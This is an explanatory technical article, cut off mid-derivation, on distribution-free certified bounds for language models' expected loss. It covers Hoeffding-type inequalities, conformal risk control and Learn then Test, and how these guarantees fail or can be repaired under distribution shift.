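# Certified bounds on the expected loss of language models when test data differ from calibration data

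## What does a certified bound on a language model's expected loss say?

A certified bound is a number that, with a stated confidence, exceeds the average loss a language model will incur on future prompts. An operator computes it from a scored sample of the model's outputs. The calculation uses only the scores, so it works for any model, including one whose weights and training data are secret. The mathematics comes from 1960s inequalities about averages of bounded quantities and from conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s to attach guarantees to any model's predictions.

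### A thousand scored answers

Suppose an operator wants to know how wrong a model's answers to factual questions will be in service. Each question in a test collection has a reference answer, and a scoring rule compares the model's answer with it and returns a *loss*, a number from 0 (good) to 1 (bad). In this example, the loss is one minus the F1 score, which measures how many words two texts share. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "Curie", every word in the answer is in the reference but half the reference is missing, so F1 is 2/3 and the loss is 1/3. The loss could also be a simple right-or-wrong mark, or the share of unsupported claims in a summary.

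The loss needs an upper limit. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) show in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* that without one, or some other restriction on the loss's distribution, a finite sample cannot give a useful upper bound on the mean. A huge loss too rare to appear in the sample could make the true mean arbitrarily large.

The *expected loss* is the average loss over the whole distribution of questions and reference answers that the model will meet. If the model picks its words partly at random, the average also covers that randomness. Most papers call the expected loss the *risk*, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines it the same way. Nobody can observe it directly, because that would require scoring the model's answers to every question users might ask.

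The operator can score a sample, called the *calibration set*. Suppose it holds n = 1,000 questions and the average loss on them is 0.30. The expected loss is probably near 0.30 but could be higher, and the bound limits how much higher.

The guarantee requires the 1,000 questions to be independent draws from the distribution. Ten questions about the same encyclopedia page are not independent draws if the model tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. In the worst case, 1,000 questions in groups of ten carry only as much information as 100 independent questions. The model and its prompt must also be final before anyone looks at the scores. A team that rewrites the prompt until the model scores well on the 1,000 questions needs a new calibration set or one of the corrections described later.

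### From the sample average to a bound

R is the expected loss, and R̂ is the average loss on the calibration set. The danger is a lucky sample, in which R̂ falls below R by some amount x or more, so we need to know how likely such a sample is.

The standard argument multiplies the shortfall by a positive number s and takes exponentials, which makes large shortfalls stand out. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds c times its own mean with probability at most 1/c. Applied here, that gives

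P(R − R̂ ≥ x) ≤ e^(−snx) × E[ e^(s(R − L₁)) × … × e^(s(R − Lₙ)) ],

where L₁ to Lₙ are the n losses. Because the draws are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the n means. Because each loss lies between 0 and 1, each of those means is at most e^(s²/8), a fact known as Hoeffding's lemma. The right-hand side is therefore at most e^(−snx + ns²/8). The argument holds for every positive s, so one may take the s that makes the expression smallest, which is s = 4x. The result is Hoeffding's inequality:

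P(R − R̂ ≥ x) ≤ e^(−2nx²).

Wassily Hoeffding published his inequality in 1963. Such bounds depend only on the endpoints of the range, according to the abstract of the reprint, *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (Hoeffding, 1994). They are called *distribution-free* because the formula is the same whether the losses cluster around 0.3 or split between 0 and 1.

To get a certified bound, choose the probability of failure δ that is tolerable, set the right-hand side equal to it and solve for x:

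U = R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With δ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, ln(1/δ) is 2.303, the fraction is 0.00115 and its square root is 0.034. The bound is U = 0.334.

So the operator can state, with 90% confidence, that the expected loss is at most 0.334. The 90% describes the procedure rather than any single bound, which is either right or wrong. If many operators each drew their own 1,000 questions and did this calculation, at most one in ten would get a bound below the true expected loss.

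Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99.9% increases the bound only from 0.334 to 0.359, because δ enters through a logarithm. But cutting the margin of 0.034 to a third takes nine times as many scored answers. With 100 questions the bound would be 0.407. The clumps of ten could also make the correct bound 0.407 for an operator who believes it is 0.334.

Hoeffding's formula is the simplest of its kind, and Bates and colleagues present it as a warm-up. One improvement skips a rounding step in the proof and keeps the exact exponent. Define

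h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

a measure of how surprising an average of a would be if the true mean were b. The sharper inequality puts the chance of a sample average as low as R̂ at no more than e^(−n·h(R̂, R)). A second improvement comes from Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, who proved that the tail probability of a sum of bounded variables is at most a constant times that of a sum of two-valued ones, in effect coin flips. In the form used here the constant is e ≈ 2.718, so the chance of so low an average is at most e times the chance that n flips of a coin with bias R give nR̂ heads or fewer.

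Both inequalities limit the same probability, so one can use the smaller limit without lowering the confidence level. The *Hoeffding–Bentkus bound* is the largest value of R for which this smaller limit is at least δ. For the running case, the sharper Hoeffding inequality alone gives 0.332 and the Bentkus inequality gives 0.327, so the certified bound drops from 0.334 to 0.327.

This is the bound in Proposition 1 of C-RAG, a framework for certifying language models that retrieve documents before they answer. Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, write it as

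α̂ = min{ h⁻¹( ln(1/δ)/n ; R̂ ), Φ⁻¹( δ/e ; n, R̂ ) }.

The first term is the value of b at which h(R̂, b) reaches ln(1/δ)/n. The second is the coin bias at which the probability of nR̂ or fewer heads in n tosses is δ/e. The printed proposition reads as though 90% of answers would have a loss below α̂, because it puts the loss of a single output inside the probability. The inequalities in the proof concern the average loss. If the questions in the running case were marked right or wrong, about three answers in ten would have a loss of 1, far above 0.327, and the certificate would still be correct.

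Neither formula uses how much the losses vary. If most losses are close to 0.30, the sample average is more reliable than Hoeffding's worst case allows, so a bound that uses the measured spread can be tighter. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample's standard deviation. A newer kind of bound works like a betting game. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, question after question, that the losses will be below some candidate value. If the true expected loss were at or above that value, the gambler could not expect to gain, and the probability of ever multiplying the starting money by 1/δ would be at most δ. If the gambler does reach that multiple, the candidate value is ruled out at confidence level 1 − δ.

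| Bound, for n = 1,000, average loss 0.30, δ = 0.1 | Certified limit |
|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | 0.334 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.327 |
| Empirical Bernstein, standard deviation of losses 0.20 | 0.322 |
| Empirical Bernstein, losses all 0 or 1 | 0.342 |
| Exact binomial, losses all 0 or 1 | 0.319 |

Bates and colleagues simulated these methods a million times per setting. They recommend a betting bound for losses with intermediate values and the exact binomial calculation for right-or-wrong losses. The normal approximation did not always reach its stated confidence, particularly when the true mean was small. Their rule of thumb is that getting a bound within 10% of the true value takes about 1,000 examples when the target is around 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01, and about 10,000 for 0.001.

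The choice of bound can determine whether a language model gets a certificate at all. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, on tasks that included answering questions and extracting names from text. At strict targets, the Hoeffding bound certified 51 of them, empirical Bernstein 72 and a betting bound 80. At looser targets, Hoeffding sometimes certified more than empirical Bernstein, so no single bound is best.

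### Two different promises

So far the operator has only measured a finished system. More often, the operator tunes a setting λ, such as the number of candidate answers shown to the user, to bring the expected loss below a *target level* α. When the operator uses the calibration data to choose λ, the choice is random, and the literature contains two guarantees about it that are easy to confuse.

The first guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen setting has an expected loss of at most α. Bates and colleagues call a system with this property a risk-controlling prediction set. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives the same guarantee for a wider class of systems.

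The second kind of guarantee, from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), is that the expected loss on the next example is at most α. It has no δ. The expectation is over both the calibration data and the test point (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024), so some calibration sets can give an expected loss above α if others give one far enough below it to compensate.

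*Conformal Risk Control* reports an experiment on open-domain question answering with Natural Questions, a collection of questions with reference answers from Wikipedia. The system returned a set of candidate answers, and the loss was one minus the F1 score of the best candidate. Angelopoulos and colleagues set the target for expected loss, α, at 0.3. They calibrated on 2,500 questions, measured the loss on the remaining 1,110, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data. The mean loss was 0.2996, almost exactly the target. The standard deviation was 0.0150, so the measured loss was above 0.3 on a large share of the splits, perhaps close to half. Part of that variation is noise from the 1,110 test questions, but the procedure also leaves almost no margin below the target.

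For α = 0.3 and n = 2,500, the method accepts a setting whose average calibration loss is up to 0.2997. A guarantee that holds with 90% probability, derived from Hoeffding's inequality, would require 0.2785 or less. When the losses vary smoothly enough with the setting, the method's guarantee on the average is also nearly tight, because the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1), which is 0.2992 here.

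Each type of guarantee implies only a weak version of the other. An operator with a high-probability guarantee at α = 0.3 and δ = 0.1 can conclude only that the expected loss, averaged over calibration sets, is at most 0.37, because it could be 1 for a tenth of those sets. If the guarantee is instead that this average is at most 0.3, there may be a chance as high as one half that the operator's own calibration set has led to an expected loss of 0.6. The theorem alone does not rule this out, although nothing this bad happened on Natural Questions.

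Which guarantee is preferable depends on how often calibration happens. Someone who recalibrates every week for a hundred customers will see something close to the average and can do without the extra margin that the high-probability version requires. Someone who calibrates once and runs the system for a year depends on a single draw of calibration data, and so has more reason to want the high-probability version. From here on, *certified bound* means the high-probability version. The name a paper uses doesn't reliably indicate which guarantee it offers. Kotte, for example, uses "conformal risk control" for a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ.

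### Choosing among many settings

A 90% bound applies to one setting, chosen before anyone saw the data. Suppose the operator tries 20 settings on the same calibration set, and all 20 are actually slightly worse than the target. Each has up to a 10% chance of appearing to meet the target by luck. If the 20 tests were independent, the chance that at least one setting appeared to meet it would be as high as 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and the operator would then deploy such a setting.

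*Learn then Test* treats this as a multiple hypothesis testing problem. For each setting on a finite list, the procedure tests the hypothesis that the expected loss exceeds α. It uses the Hoeffding–Bentkus inequality to compute a p-value, a number that, if the hypothesis is true, falls below any threshold u with probability at most u. In the running example, with an average loss of 0.30 on 1,000 questions and a target of 0.35, the p-value is about 0.001.

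The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which passes only settings whose p-value is at most δ/N, where N is the number of settings on the list. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of passing any bad setting is at most N × δ/N = δ. With 20 settings and δ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.005, and the setting above passes. The margin in Hoeffding's formula grows from 0.034 for one setting to 0.051 for 20 and 0.068 for 1,000. This increase is modest for a long list, though it can be enough to prevent certification. The guarantee covers all the passing settings at once, so the operator may pick the cheapest or fastest of them using the same data.

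Bonferroni's argument does not require the tests to be independent. Here they are dependent because they all use the same 1,000 questions, so a hard batch makes every setting look worse. Kang and colleagues use the correction in C-RAG's second proposition, but their proof multiplies probabilities as if the tests were independent. The conclusion still holds because it follows from adding the probabilities instead, which does not require independence.

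Another method tests the settings in an order fixed in advance, each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. It can go wrong only by passing the first bad setting in the order, which happens with probability at most δ, so δ need not be divided among the tests. Angelopoulos and colleagues found this method considerably more powerful than Bonferroni in their experiments. Its weakness is that a bad setting near the start of the order ends the search early.

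### Why monotone losses are easier

A loss is *monotone* when raising the tuning parameter can only move the loss in one direction. In the Natural Questions experiment, the loss is monotone in the number of candidate answers shown, because adding candidates can never make the best one worse. It may not be monotone in the number of retrieved documents, since an extra document may supply the answer to one question and distract the model on another.

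If the loss falls as a setting λ rises, the operator can scan a continuous range of settings without correcting for multiple comparisons. Bates and colleagues compute an ordinary upper bound on the expected loss at each λ, then choose the smallest λ for which the bounds at that value and all higher values are below α. Let λ* be the value at which the true expected loss is exactly α. If the expected loss at the chosen λ exceeds α, then the chosen λ is below λ*, so the bound at λ* must be below α and has therefore failed. Because λ* does not depend on the data, the probability of this failure is at most δ.

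The average promise has a short proof too, and it shows exactly where monotonicity enters. Imagine knowing the loss on the next question as well as on the n calibration questions, and let λ′ be the smallest setting at which all n + 1 losses average at most α. The next question is no different in kind from the others and could equally have been any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ′ is at most α. In practice that loss is unknown. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore fill the gap with the worst possible value, 1, and choose the smallest λ that satisfies

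(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

This λ is at least as high as λ′, and the loss never increases as λ rises, so the guarantee for λ′ also holds for this λ. Without monotonicity, that last step fails. The same paper constructs non-monotone losses for which the expected loss at the chosen λ is arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target.

The crudest repair for a non-monotone loss replaces the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any higher one, which makes it monotone. This keeps the guarantee, but gives useful results only if the original loss was nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) explains that one can instead apply the operation to the average curve, which yields a lower curve, but that this variant compares the curve directly with α and drops the finite-sample correction. *Conformal Risk Control* proves the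 variant valid only in the limit of large samples.

In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) argues that the proof needs stability rather than monotonicity: adding or removing one example should hardly change the loss at the chosen setting. Monotone losses meet this condition automatically. For an arbitrary bounded loss, he limits the choice to a grid, assumes that one setting on it is perfectly safe, and proves an average guarantee with an added term that shrinks roughly like 1/√n. With 1,000 examples and a grid of 101 settings, this term is about 0.075, so a target of 0.30 yields a guarantee of 0.375. The monotone method adds only about 0.001 to account for its missing example. The added term is much smaller for better-behaved losses, but for general ones the high-probability method with a multiple-testing correction remains competitive.

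### How the tools reached language models

Most early applications of these bounds were outside language modelling. Bates and colleagues worked on image classification, tumour segmentation and protein structure, and *Learn then Test* covered computer vision and tabular medical data. By 2022, question answering was one of four examples in *Conformal Risk Control*, using a model that extracted its answers from retrieved passages.

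C-RAG applied the high-probability tools to generated text in 2024. Kang and colleagues had the model Llama-2-7b write answers using examples retrieved from a store of more than six million documents. The loss was one minus ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap with a reference. They could vary how many examples the system retrieved, how many answers it generated and how different those answers had to be from one another. The loss is not guaranteed to be monotone in these three parameters, so they built on Bates and colleagues for the bound and on *Learn then Test* for choosing the parameters. On four text-generation datasets, at δ = 0.1, the certified bounds were above the losses measured on random test samples, sometimes only slightly. Retrieving more examples lowered the bounds.

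By 2026 researchers were using the same methods to decide how fast to run a model. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) use them to decide when a reasoning model should stop thinking, either because it is confident or because it is not making progress. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply *Learn then Test* to models that write several words in parallel, where faster settings commit to words while the model's confidence in them is still low. Their procedure, Redline, counts a loss of 1 whenever the standard setting answers a prompt correctly and the faster one fails. It computes exact binomial p-values and corrects them by Holm's method, which passes at least as many settings as Bonferroni's and also remains valid when the tests are dependent.

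With seven settings to choose from, a target of 0.10 and δ = 0.10, Redline selected one that produced 37.5% more text per computation step on 1,012 mathematics problems and lowered overall accuracy by four points. On programming tasks, no faster setting passed at that target, so Redline kept the standard one. Lee and colleagues also tried the usual practice of taking the fastest setting whose mean accuracy stays within some tolerance of the standard setting's. On mathematics problems, a tolerance loose enough to match Redline's speed with one model made the rule exceed the 0.10 limit in most data splits with another.

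All this work allows the training data to come from anywhere, as Bates and colleagues remark, but requires the calibration examples and later prompts to come from the same distribution. An operator cannot enforce that requirement once users are writing the prompts.

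## Why does the bound fail when the test data change, and what must be assumed to restore it?

The certificates in the running example apply to P, the distribution that supplied the 1,000 calibration questions. In service, the system receives questions from a different distribution, Q, so one step of Hoeffding's proof fails. That step also shows how large the error is.

### Where the proof needs equal distributions

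Hoeffding's lemma applies to e^(s(R − L)) only because R is the mean of L, so that R − L averages zero. Write R_P and R_Q for the expected loss under the two distributions, and suppose the new questions are harder by g = R_Q − R_P. Putting R_Q in place of R multiplies each of the n factors by e^(sg), and the inequality becomes

P(R_Q − R̂ ≥ x) ≤ e^(−2n(x − g)²), for x greater than g.

The operator therefore needs a margin of 0.034 plus g, and the calibration scores contain no information about g. If the new questions are easier, g is negative and the old certificate remains valid, but it is looser than necessary.

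Collecting more calibration data makes the problem worse. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and the expected loss is 0.30 under P and 0.35 under Q. With 100 calibration questions, the simple Hoeffding bound falls below 0.35 about 11% of the time, close to the 10% failure rate the operator agreed to. This rises to 87% with 1,000 questions and to practically 100% with 10,000. The margin shrinks while g stays at 0.05, so the bound approaches 0.30, the expected loss under P.

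The guarantee on the average fails for a related reason. Its proof assumes that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling the examples leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the next question is equally likely to have been any of the n + 1. This assumption fails when the next question comes from Q and the others come from P.

### No useful certificate survives every shift

No formula can give a useful bound that holds for every Q. Take any procedure that turns calibration scores into a bound U, and suppose there are prompts that never occur under P and on which the model always incurs a loss of 1, such as questions about a private database it has never seen. Let Q consist entirely of those prompts, so that R_Q = 1. For the bound to hold with probability 1 − δ under this Q, U must be at least 1 with probability 1 − δ. The calibration set comes from P, so the distribution of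 U is the same whatever Q is. The procedure must therefore return a bound of at least 1 with probability 1 − δ for every Q, which is uninformative because the loss was already known not to exceed 1.

The argument also holds when the prompts are possible but rare. If they make up one in 100,000 prompts under P, a calibration set of 1,000 will contain none of them 99% of the time.

Seeing the new prompts without scoring the answers does not restore the bound either. The model could answer all the new prompts correctly in one world and none in another, with the same calibration data and the same new prompts in both. The operator sees identical data in both worlds and so must announce the same bound. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) states that bounding error under shift is "fundamentally impossible without assumptions".

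### The simplest repair

The weakest useful assumption is that Q is not too far from P. The *total variation distance* between two distributions, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when some event has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other.

Let z stand for a complete scored example (prompt, reference and output), with probability p(z) under P and q(z) under Q. Then

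R_Q − R_P = Σ L(z) × [q(z) − p(z)] ≤ Σ over q > p of [q(z) − p(z)] = TV(P, Q).

The inequality follows from dropping the terms for examples that are rarer under Q, which cannot be positive, and replacing the loss on the other examples with its maximum, 1. This leaves the extra probability that Q gives to those other examples, which is the total variation distance. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) states the same result for a loss between any two limits A and B, where the distance is multiplied by B − A.

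So the operator can add the distance to the certified bound. If TV(P, Q) is at most 0.05, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound of 0.327 becomes 0.377, at the same 90% confidence. At a distance of 0.673, the bound reaches 1 and is useless. The impossibility proof uses the extreme case, a distance of 1.

No smaller addition works for every loss, because the loss could be 1 on exactly the examples that are more likely under Q and 0 on the rest. For a particular loss, the addition can be far larger than necessary. Suppose a history assistant has an average loss of 0.2 on questions about people and 0.7 on questions about dates. If 80% of the questions are about people, the expected loss is 0.30. If schools adopt the assistant and the mix becomes half and half, the expected loss rises to 0.45. The total variation distance is 0.3, so the bound is 0.60. The bound is too high because it allows for a loss of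 1 on the added date questions and 0 on the questions they replace, when the actual difference is 0.5.

Knowing more about the shift gives a tighter bound. If the operator knows that 95% of the new traffic follows P and the other 5% comes from some other distribution, then R_Q is at most 0.95 × 0.327 + 0.05 = 0.361, instead of 0.377.

### Three ways the data can change

The history assistant's new mix is an example of *covariate shift*, in which the proportions of the prompts change but the loss on any given prompt keeps the same distribution. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) shows that this case is easier because one can first average the loss for each prompt, and then only the distribution of prompts matters. The calibration set already contains the necessary losses, but in the wrong proportions.

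The loss for a given prompt can also change. If an election brings in a new prime minister and the model keeps giving the old name, its loss on the prompt "Who is the prime minister?" rises from 0 to 1. A supplier can change the loss on thousands of prompts at once by replacing the model behind an unchanged product name. Monitoring the prompts alone can't detect either change, because the prompts stay the same. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the corresponding impossibility result for classifiers. Without labels from the new data, nobody can guarantee prediction sets that are both valid and usefully small for every class, unless they assume some restriction on how the labels depend on the inputs.

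Reweighting does not help with prompts of a kind missing from the calibration set. If every calibration question was in English and users start writing in Swahili, the change is visible in the log immediately, but the calibration set contains no losses on Swahili questions. This is formally a covariate shift, since the model's behaviour in Swahili may be stable, but reweighting can only use the English questions already in the set. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that when calibration data do not cover the new inputs, the loss on them may be impossible to estimate consistently without further assumptions.

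Real shifts mix all three kinds of change. A new group of customers changes how often each topic comes up, raises some topics nobody has asked about before, and may want different answers to familiar questions.

### Longer problems and a different exam

Wang and colleagues tested their rules for stopping a reasoning model early under two data shifts. These rules can accept a confident wrong answer or give up on a problem that the model would have solved. The rule for giving up stops the model if its confidence does not rise on a schedule tied to the number of tokens generated so far.

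Wang and colleagues first tested Qwen3-8B on 1,189 problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, calibrating on shorter problems and testing on longer ones. The loss from confident wrong answers hardly worsened, except when the stopping signal was the number of tokens. The loss from giving up was not robust to the change, which they attribute to the schedule, whose shape depends on how long the reasoning runs. Presumably a schedule fitted to short problems requires confidence too soon on long ones.

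In the second test, the calibration problems came from AIME, an American mathematics competition (1,011 problems), and the test problems came from GPQA-Diamond (198 difficult science questions), which the model solves much less often. The test loss was far above the target when thresholds were chosen without allowing for sampling error, but stayed below it when they were chosen with Hoeffding's margin.

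That second result is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues calibrated on only 50 problems, for which Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.1 is 0.15. If the shift tests used similarly small sets, a margin meant for sampling error could have happened to cover a sizeable shift as well. With 1,000 calibration problems, the margin would be 0.034, and the same shift might push the loss above the bound.

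Wang and colleagues also describe how a shift in one rule can break the guarantee on the other. Suppose 30 of 100 confident answers are wrong. The rule for giving up should mainly remove problems the model would get wrong. If after a shift it removes 10% of those and 40% of the problems the model would get right, 27 wrong answers and 42 right ones remain, and the error rate rises from 30% to 39%. They think this would take an extreme shift, but they concede that "distribution shift tends to break all guarantees".

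### What the operator has to supply

Three kinds of assumption can restore a guarantee, and each puts a different burden on the operator.

| Assumption | What the operator must supply | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Q lies within a stated distance of P | A figure for the distance, and a reason to believe it | Any larger shift |
| The operator knows or can estimate how much more common each prompt is under Q | Prompts from the new traffic, and grounds for thinking that the loss for a given prompt is unchanged | Wholly new prompts; changed answers or models |
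| Scores keep arriving after deployment | A supply of scored live answers | Errors made before the scores arrive |

A limit on the distance between the calibration and test distributions covers all three kinds of shift, provided they are small. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* describes the general method, which is to choose a class of distributions that contains Q, find the largest rise in expected loss over that class, and add it to the original bound. The total variation bound is one instance. The method doesn't specify how large the class should be, and a larger class loosens the bound even if no shift occurs.

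The second assumption concerns *importance weights*, the ratios of each prompt's frequency under Q to its frequency under P. In the history example they are 2.5 for date questions and 0.625 for questions about people. A limit on the size of the weights is not enough to restore the guarantee. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study a system that must answer at least a set share of prompts and keep errors among its answers below a target. They prove that no procedure can reliably certify both requirements over every shift with limited but unknown weights, however many scored calibration examples and unscored new prompts it has. They restore the guarantee by assuming that the weight is constant within each of a set of prompt categories fixed in advance.

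Of the three, only feedback measures the new losses directly. It requires someone to keep scoring answers, and it changes what the operator can promise, usually from a bound stated before launch to control of the average loss over time.

It is hard to find an assumption so mild that nobody would dispute it, as the 2023 paper on disagreement discrepancy acknowledges. The paper's central assumption is equivalent to its bound, apart from terms due to finite samples, so accepting the assumption amounts to accepting the bound.

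### Two extensions for monotone losses

Two extensions to shifted data already existed when researchers applied these methods to generated text. Both give the average kind of guarantee and require a monotone loss.

In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues deal with covariate shift by weighting each calibration loss. For a new prompt x, with w the importance weight, they choose the smallest λ that satisfies

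[ w(X₁)L₁(λ) + … + w(Xₙ)Lₙ(λ) + w(x) ] / [ w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x) ] ≤ α.

With equal weights this is the ordinary rule. The unknown loss on the new prompt again counts as 1, but now with weight w(x), so the system becomes more cautious on prompts that calibration under-represents. Suppose the calibration weights add up to 1,000 and the target is 0.3. If w(x) is above about 429, no setting can meet the target even if every calibration loss is zero, and the method falls back on its most cautious setting. A wholly new prompt has infinite weight, so the method always uses that setting for it. The guarantee then depends on the assumption that the most cautious setting is safe for every prompt.

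The proof assumes the weights are known. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that one can estimate them from unscored test prompts, but leave the analysis of estimated weights to later work. They ran no experiment on this extension.

For arbitrary shifts, they also give a total variation bound. As printed, it sums the distances between the test example and each of the n calibration examples instead of averaging them. With 1,000 calibration examples, a distance of 0.001 for each would add 1 to the target and make the bound useless. The simple argument above gives a much tighter bound when all the calibration examples come from P. The expected loss of whichever setting is chosen using the data rises by at most TV(P, Q), so only 0.001 is added to the target.

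Farinhas and colleagues address data that change gradually, so that no single P describes the calibration set. The operator fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration example in advance, usually giving recent examples more weight, and then applies the same kind of rule. The expected loss is at most α plus a weighted average of distances. Each distance measures how much the joint distribution changes when one calibration example is swapped with the test example.

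Giving more weight to recent examples can reduce the addition to α. Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.0005 in total variation at each step and there are 1,000 past examples. With equal weights, the addition can be as large as 0.50. If each example instead gets 0.99 times the weight of the next more recent one, the addition is at most about 0.10. But the weights then add up to only 99, so the calibration set counts for about a tenth of its size.

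Farinhas and colleagues tested those decaying weights on synthetic data, in a task where the system predicts which of ten labels apply. The loss was the share of correct labels missed, and the target was 0.2. They averaged results over ten trials of 2,000 time steps each.

| Average loss, target 0.2 | Standard method | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.191 | 0.181 |
| Two abrupt changes | 0.246 | 0.196 |
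| Gradual drift | 0.225 | 0.182 |

The weighted method met the target in both shifted settings, but its theorem guarantees only a weaker bound of 0.2 plus a term that depends on the true distances. An operator would not normally know those distances.

Their language experiment reused Natural Questions and gave more weight to calibration questions closer in meaning to the test question. The weighted method had the same loss as the standard method, 0.30, with slightly smaller sets of candidate answers (23.0 on average, against 24.6). The splits were random, so calibration and test questions came from the same distribution, and the experiment did not test how the method performs under a shift. The weights also depended on the test question, which the main theorem does not allow, although a looser version does.

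### When the loss is not monotone

Text generation often breaks the monotonicity requirement. In C-RAG's procedure, the model generates answers until it has collected a set number, rejecting any that are too similar to an earlier one. The loss depends on the best answer collected. Suppose the question is who won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, the reference is "Marie Curie", and the system collects two answers. The model generates, in order, "Pierre Curie", "Professor Pierre Curie", "Marie Curie" and "Henri Becquerel". Suppose also that word overlap (the F1 score) measures both similarity and quality.

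With a similarity limit of 0.4, the system rejects the second and third answers as too close to the first and keeps Pierre Curie and Becquerel, for a loss of 0.5. At 0.6 it rejects only the professor and keeps Marie Curie, for a loss of 0. At 0.9 it accepts the professor and stops at two answers, before reaching Marie Curie, so the loss is 0.5 again. Either raising or lowering the limit can therefore increase the loss.

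Lee and colleagues measured something similar in the models that write several words in parallel. The settings with the strictest confidence requirement ran more slowly than the standard setting, yet still failed on some prompts where the standard setting succeeded. A system with several settings may have no obvious order from least to most cautious. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses the monotone rule to limit hallucinations, which depend on one threshold. To limit omissions, it has to choose from a two-dimensional grid of settings, so it uses *Learn then Test* instead.

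Angelopoulos's later stability argument removes the monotonicity condition but still requires exchangeable data. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* also allows the test data to differ from the calibration data if the weights are known and bounded, with a penalty proportional to the largest weight.

When the distance between P and Q is limited, the step from P to Q works for any loss between 0 and 1. Monotonicity helps in choosing a setting, but it matters less than the two early extensions suggest. An operator with a target of 0.35 and a shift of at most 0.05 in total variation can run *Learn then Test* with a target of 0.30. With probability 1 − δ, every setting that passes then has an expected loss of at most 0.35 under Q, whether or not the loss is monotone. Kang and colleagues present C-RAG's guarantee as the first for generated text that covers general bounded losses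 under shift. It differs from this cruder construction mainly in measuring the shift by Hellinger distance instead of total variation.

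## How does a limit on the size of the shift become a limit on the loss?

The total variation bound uses only the fact that losses cannot exceed 1. If the operator limits the Hellinger distance between P and Q instead, the bound also depends on the average and spread of the losses, and the margin for a shift shrinks when either is small. The first step is to find the largest expected loss under any Q within Hellinger distance ρ of P. The second is to replace the unobservable quantities in the result with limits computed from the calibration set.

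### Distributions as directions

The *Hellinger distance* compares the square roots of probabilities. If p(z) and q(z) are again the probabilities of a complete scored example z under P and Q, then

H(P, Q)² = ½ Σ [√p(z) − √q(z)]² = 1 − Σ √(p(z) q(z)).

The second form comes from expanding the square, since each set of probabilities adds up to 1. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no examples in common. Some textbooks leave out the ½, which raises the maximum distance to √2, so an operator who copies a radius from elsewhere should check which definition it uses.

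When the history assistant's mix of people and date questions goes from 80:20 to 50:50, the sum is √(0.8 × 0.5) + √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.949, so H² is 0.051 and H is 0.227. We can calculate H from the topic proportions alone because nothing else about the examples changes. If the supplier also replaced the model, the distance between complete examples could be larger for the same change in topic mix.

The square roots have a convenient geometry. A list of all the values √p(z) is a vector of length 1, because its squares add up to 1. Every distribution therefore corresponds to a direction, and Σ√(pq) is the cosine of the angle between two directions. A limit of ρ on the distance is the same as a limit of θ on the angle, where

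cos θ = 1 − ρ².

A radius of 0.1 allows an angle of 8.1 degrees, a radius of 0.2 allows 16.3 degrees, and a radius of 1 allows a right angle.

The angle θ gives some idea of how large these shifts are. If a share s of Q consists of wholly new prompts and the rest follows P, the sum is √(1 − s). The largest share that fits within the radius is therefore sin²θ, or ρ²(2 − ρ²), which is 2.0% of the traffic at ρ = 0.1 and 7.8% at ρ = 0.2. The total variation distance is at most sin θ, which is 0.141 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.28 at ρ = 0.2.

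Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, used the Hellinger distance so that they could treat the model as a black box. Their bound requires only an upper limit on the loss. Many earlier certificates relied on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the examples to turn P into Q. A small move guarantees a small change in loss only if the loss varies smoothly with the input. One must also calculate how smoothly, which is impractical for large networks. A language model's loss may not vary smoothly, since changing one word of a prompt can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

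### When every answer is right or wrong

Take a loss of 0 or 1 first, so that the expected loss is an error rate. Call it e under P and e′ under Q, and split the sum Σ√(pq) into the examples the model gets wrong and those it gets right. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts the sum of products ab at no more than √(Σa²) × √(Σb²). The wrong examples therefore contribute at most √(ee′), and the right ones at most √((1 − e)(1 − e′)). Since Q lies within ρ of P,

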